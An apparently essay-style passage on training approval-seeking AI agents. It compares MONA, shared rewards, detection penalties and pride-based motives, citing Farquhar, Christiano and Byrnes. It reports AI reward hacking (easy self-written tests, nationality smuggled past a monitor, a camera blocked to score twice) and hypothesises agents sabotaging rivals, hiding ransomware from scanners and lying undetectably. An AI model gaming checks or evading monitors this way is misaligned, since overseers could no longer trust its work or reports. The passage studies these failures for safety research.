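*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *γ* is the discount factor. MONA chooses it to maximise

*r*₁ + *a*₁

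where *a*₁ is the overseer's own forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to do things that take many steps, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. In the earlier example, an agent can give up 1 unit of approval to make its rival lose 20, and it receives a share *s* of those 20. If that share arrives next month, an agent trained with MONA counts only the 1 unit it gives up, so it won't spoil even if *s* is 1. This works even if the editor doesn't notice the spoiling, as long as she doesn't reward it in her forecast.

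The experiments had no second agent, so applying their results to rivals is an inference. They tested whether agents would set up an undeserved reward over several steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The researchers rewarded it for writing correct tests and then for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

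In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from its own rewrite. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary without the monitor detecting it. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

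The third was a small grid game in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when a box goes in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Using the project's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

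The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary according to whether a separate, unchanging model made the right decision after reading it. The agent learned to sway that model with its tone, and its summaries again conveyed the applicant's nationality. An editor would make a similar mistake if she rated an assistant's plan by how well her month turned out, because a rival's failure could make the month turn out well for the assistant.

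MONA's main drawback is lower performance. Farquhar and colleagues say it will achieve less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. They give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer couldn't have approved of it in advance. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first.

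Using an AI's learned predictions of approval may reduce task performance even further. Heath replaced the game's perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of his results come from a single run. The lack of cheating is weak evidence that the method prevents it, because an agent that fails this often has little chance to cheat.

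MONA also doesn't remove competition that is rewarded immediately. If the editor divides today's hours according to today's effort, two short-sighted assistants will still put in 25 units each in the contest model. They also can't hold each other to less effort by threatening to retaliate next week, because next week's rewards don't count for them. An assistant could still add a remark about a colleague's sloppiness to a draft if the editor liked the draft better for it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't prevent flattery or any other trick that works within one step. Byrnes describes a similar trade-off in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where an AGI that wants immediate approval becomes a sycophant and one that wants eventual approval brainwashes people.

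It's also hard to see how a brain-like AGI could learn this way. Its critic predicts future reward, and setting *γ* to zero would leave it with nothing to predict.

### Giving everyone the same reward

Designers could instead reward each agent with the sum of all agents' approval. A spoiler's reward would then include its rival's loss. In the usual example, the spoiler's own approval changes by 20*s* − 1 and its rival's by −20, so the total changes by 20*s* − 21, which is negative even if the spoiler gains all the approval its rival loses. Competing for the editor's hours also becomes pointless, because the total is the same however she divides them.

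But now an agent gets rewarded for other agents' work. Suppose the editor asks both assistants a question and will give each of them 10 units of approval if either one answers. The programmers subtract 1 unit from an agent's reward for the computing power it uses to answer. An assistant that answers gets 9, while one that lets its colleague answer gets 10, so each would rather wait for the other.

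Free-riding gets worse if the programmers reward each agent with the group's average approval instead of the sum, perhaps to keep the numbers small. Suppose each of ten assistants can check its sources, which earns 1 unit of approval but takes computing power that subtracts 0.3 from its own reward. An assistant rewarded with the sum gains 0.7 by checking, but one rewarded with the average gets only a tenth of the approval, so it would lose 0.2 and skips the check.

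Even an agent rewarded for the full sum of everyone's approval may not learn that its own work matters. If each agent's approval varies independently by 5 units from day to day, an agent that sees only its own approval would need about 25 days to reduce the random error in its average to 1 unit. The total for a hundred such agents varies by 50 units, so the same precision takes about 2,500 days. In the meantime, an idle agent gets high rewards whenever its colleagues do well.

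A shared reward also discourages honest criticism. If an assistant reveals that a colleague invented a quotation, the colleague might lose 20 units of the editor's approval and the assistant might gain 5. The total falls by 15, so both are better off if the assistant keeps quiet, unless the editor is grateful enough to offset the colleague's loss. The reward is also shared only within the group. If two companies each have their own AIs share a reward, many small rivals become two large ones, which is when sabotage is most rewarding.

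### Making foul play expensive

People usually disapprove of sabotage, so an agent that wants approval already has something to lose by it. Let *G* be what the agent gains from spoiling, *p* the probability that the editor finds out, and *F* the approval it then loses. Spoiling doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose the rival loses 20 units, the agent gains half of them, and the effort reduces that gain by 1, so *G* is 9. If the editor would withdraw 30 units from the agent on finding out, she deters it as long as her chance of finding out is above 30%.

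A more capable agent can lower that chance. Suppose its sabotage leaves some number of traces, such as a deleted file or an odd excuse, and the editor has a 10% chance of noticing each one. With *k* traces, she finds out with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ:

| Traces left | Chance the editor finds out | Expected change in the agent's approval | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | −3.3 | 22 |
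| 3 | 27% | +0.9 | 33 |
| 1 | 10% | +6.0 | 90 |

A clumsy agent behaves itself and a careful one doesn't, though both want exactly the same thing.

Raising the penalty helps only up to a point, because an agent with 50 units of approval can't lose 90. Large penalties can also give agents a reason to make false accusations. If half of a disgraced rival's 90 units would pass to its accuser, framing the rival is worth 45 units, five times as much as the original sabotage.

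The rating scale can also cause problems. Christiano imagines an agent that must decide whether to drive over a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the agent will cross, since crossing is probably best. He suggests giving a very bad rating for crossing when that is the wrong choice. Sabotage that the editor will probably miss also needs a very bad rating when it is caught, which a scale that stops at zero doesn't allow.

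Training an agent against a detector may teach it to hide what the detector looks for. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that discovers it can earn money by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, but further training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Their loan model did get past its monitor and received almost no penalties. This isn't clear evidence that penalties taught it to hide, because the model also hid mentions of nationality in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the monitor to reward them. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality even before training.

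Choosing work for review at random, as in the last remedy for scarce reviewers, would stop an agent from avoiding the check. But a reviewer who looked at the right file might still not understand it.

Other agents could help watch for cheating, since an agent with Approval Reward may denounce a cheat to impress someone it admires, as in the earlier example of Carol and Ella. But a commenter on *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) pointed out that this works only where people already see criticizing cheats as a sign of honesty, so something else must have started the habit. Byrnes's answer relies on anger at people who make our lives worse. He would remove that anger from an AGI, which would then have to pick up the habit from humans. It would also pick up its idols' norms, and Byrnes notes that following norms can mean being honest or being ruthless, depending on whom one admires.

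### Pride that needs no audience

Sabotage would be much easier to deter if the agent lost reward for it whether or not it got caught. If the agent in the table also lost 10 units of reward through shame, it would refrain even if the editor had no chance of finding out. Byrnes thinks pride can work like this in people.

*Social drives 2* traces pride to the habit of imagining other people's approval. Over time, this habit shapes which of their desires people endorse. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks and sneer at reading will describe an evening with a book as giving in to a bad habit, but she would say that of the walk if her friends were bookish. Similarly, an agent whose idols admired fairness might come to treat an urge to undercut a colleague as something to resist.

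Byrnes's main example in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* is Alex, who admires Hugh and knows that Hugh prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad and he tends to drop it. This imagined reaction plays the same role as the overseer's predicted rating in Christiano's proposal. Nobody has to shorten Alex's planning horizon, because he feels the disapproval while he is still considering the plan. Byrnes adds that Alex may still trick Hugh if other considerations outweigh the bad feeling.

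A commenter objected that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was trying to understand a motive and had no plan to copy it directly. He thinks pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval but isn't a plan to get more of it. People sometimes act out of pride when they are sure nobody will ever know, or even when they are sure those they care about most will despise them for it.

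In the *Notes*, Byrnes writes a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about whether pride would survive in an agent far more powerful than everyone around it. The pessimist begins with the theory that people mostly seek prestige, a motive that would lead a superintelligence to the brainwashing described earlier. The pessimist then argues that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies whose discovery was almost inconceivable, so nothing would deter it from lying. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

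The optimist replies that some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. They have no reason to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them, because it doesn't exist. The pessimist concedes that this may work for a while, but thinks pride needs occasional contact with people who might really catch us. He points out that people start to behave strangely or badly in isolation and when they hold unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since in Byrnes's view he stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore. The optimist adds that programmers could perhaps find whatever makes the contact necessary and adjust it.

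The optimist's best argument comes from Byrnes's account of his own honesty. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he's right, he hardly minds disagreeing with someone in public, even if he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. If he feared only disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more than the lie. He concludes that he mainly fears falling short of his self-image. Mere fear of getting caught, he says, would make a ruthless AGI wait until it had a really good plan.

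This evidence is one person's introspection and the example of one politician, Lee, who still depended on the cooperation of millions of people. It shows that a human brain can have this motive, but not that the motive would last long in a mind that nobody could check. Byrnes himself thinks it would survive only if designers set it up in the right way.

### Person-first and desire-first pride

Byrnes uses the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur, to describe two ways pride can develop. On the "person-first" path, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and enjoys their admiration. On the "desire-first" path, Bob starts out loving wine. He finds other enthusiasts exciting, so he comes to admire them, and then he takes pride in being the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes also suspects another mechanism, in which Bob's own delight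 in wine blends into his sense of how others feel about him, but is unsure how it works.

A designer could start an AGI on the person-first path by choosing whom it admires, but she couldn't choose what it learned from that person's approval. Suppose Hugh approves of the AGI a thousand times. It may have been honest in many of those cases, but Hugh approved in all of them, so wanting Hugh's approval fits the record better than wanting to be honest. A learner that is always predicting what happens next also gets practice at predicting Hugh's reactions, which helps it seem honest. Byrnes expects this path to end in a conventional status drive.

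He considers the possibility that the AGI would learn honest ways to win approval before sneaky ones, so that programmers could solve the problem by freezing its desires at the right moment. He doubts that it would learn the honest ways first.

An AGI with a conventional status drive would compete for rank, which an absolute reward was supposed to prevent. Without being told to outrank anyone, it would use the editor's time, her good opinion and her colleagues' mistakes to raise its own standing.

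Byrnes would start the desire-first path with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He thinks these can grow, in someone who also has Approval Reward, into a stable pride in being honest and clear, and in sharing what one has worked out. He explains his own scrupulousness this way, and admits that he may like the idea partly because it's familiar. His pessimist calls it a Rube Goldberg plan and asks whether it would survive new technology, new ideas and extreme power. His optimist can only answer that nobody would have thought of it without the human example, so there may be a simpler version to find.

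Byrnes doesn't discuss one advantage of the desire-first path: it gives agents less reason to compete, because one agent's understanding doesn't reduce another's. If one assistant works out why a source is unreliable and explains it, the other understands it too and has lost nothing. An agent that mainly wanted to understand things would welcome a clever colleague and have little reason to hide a source from it.

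An agent that loves understanding things would still have Approval Reward, so it could want credit for what it worked out. Only one person can be the first to make a discovery, however many people come to understand it. Newton and Leibniz both loved understanding things, but they and their followers spent years fighting over who had invented calculus.
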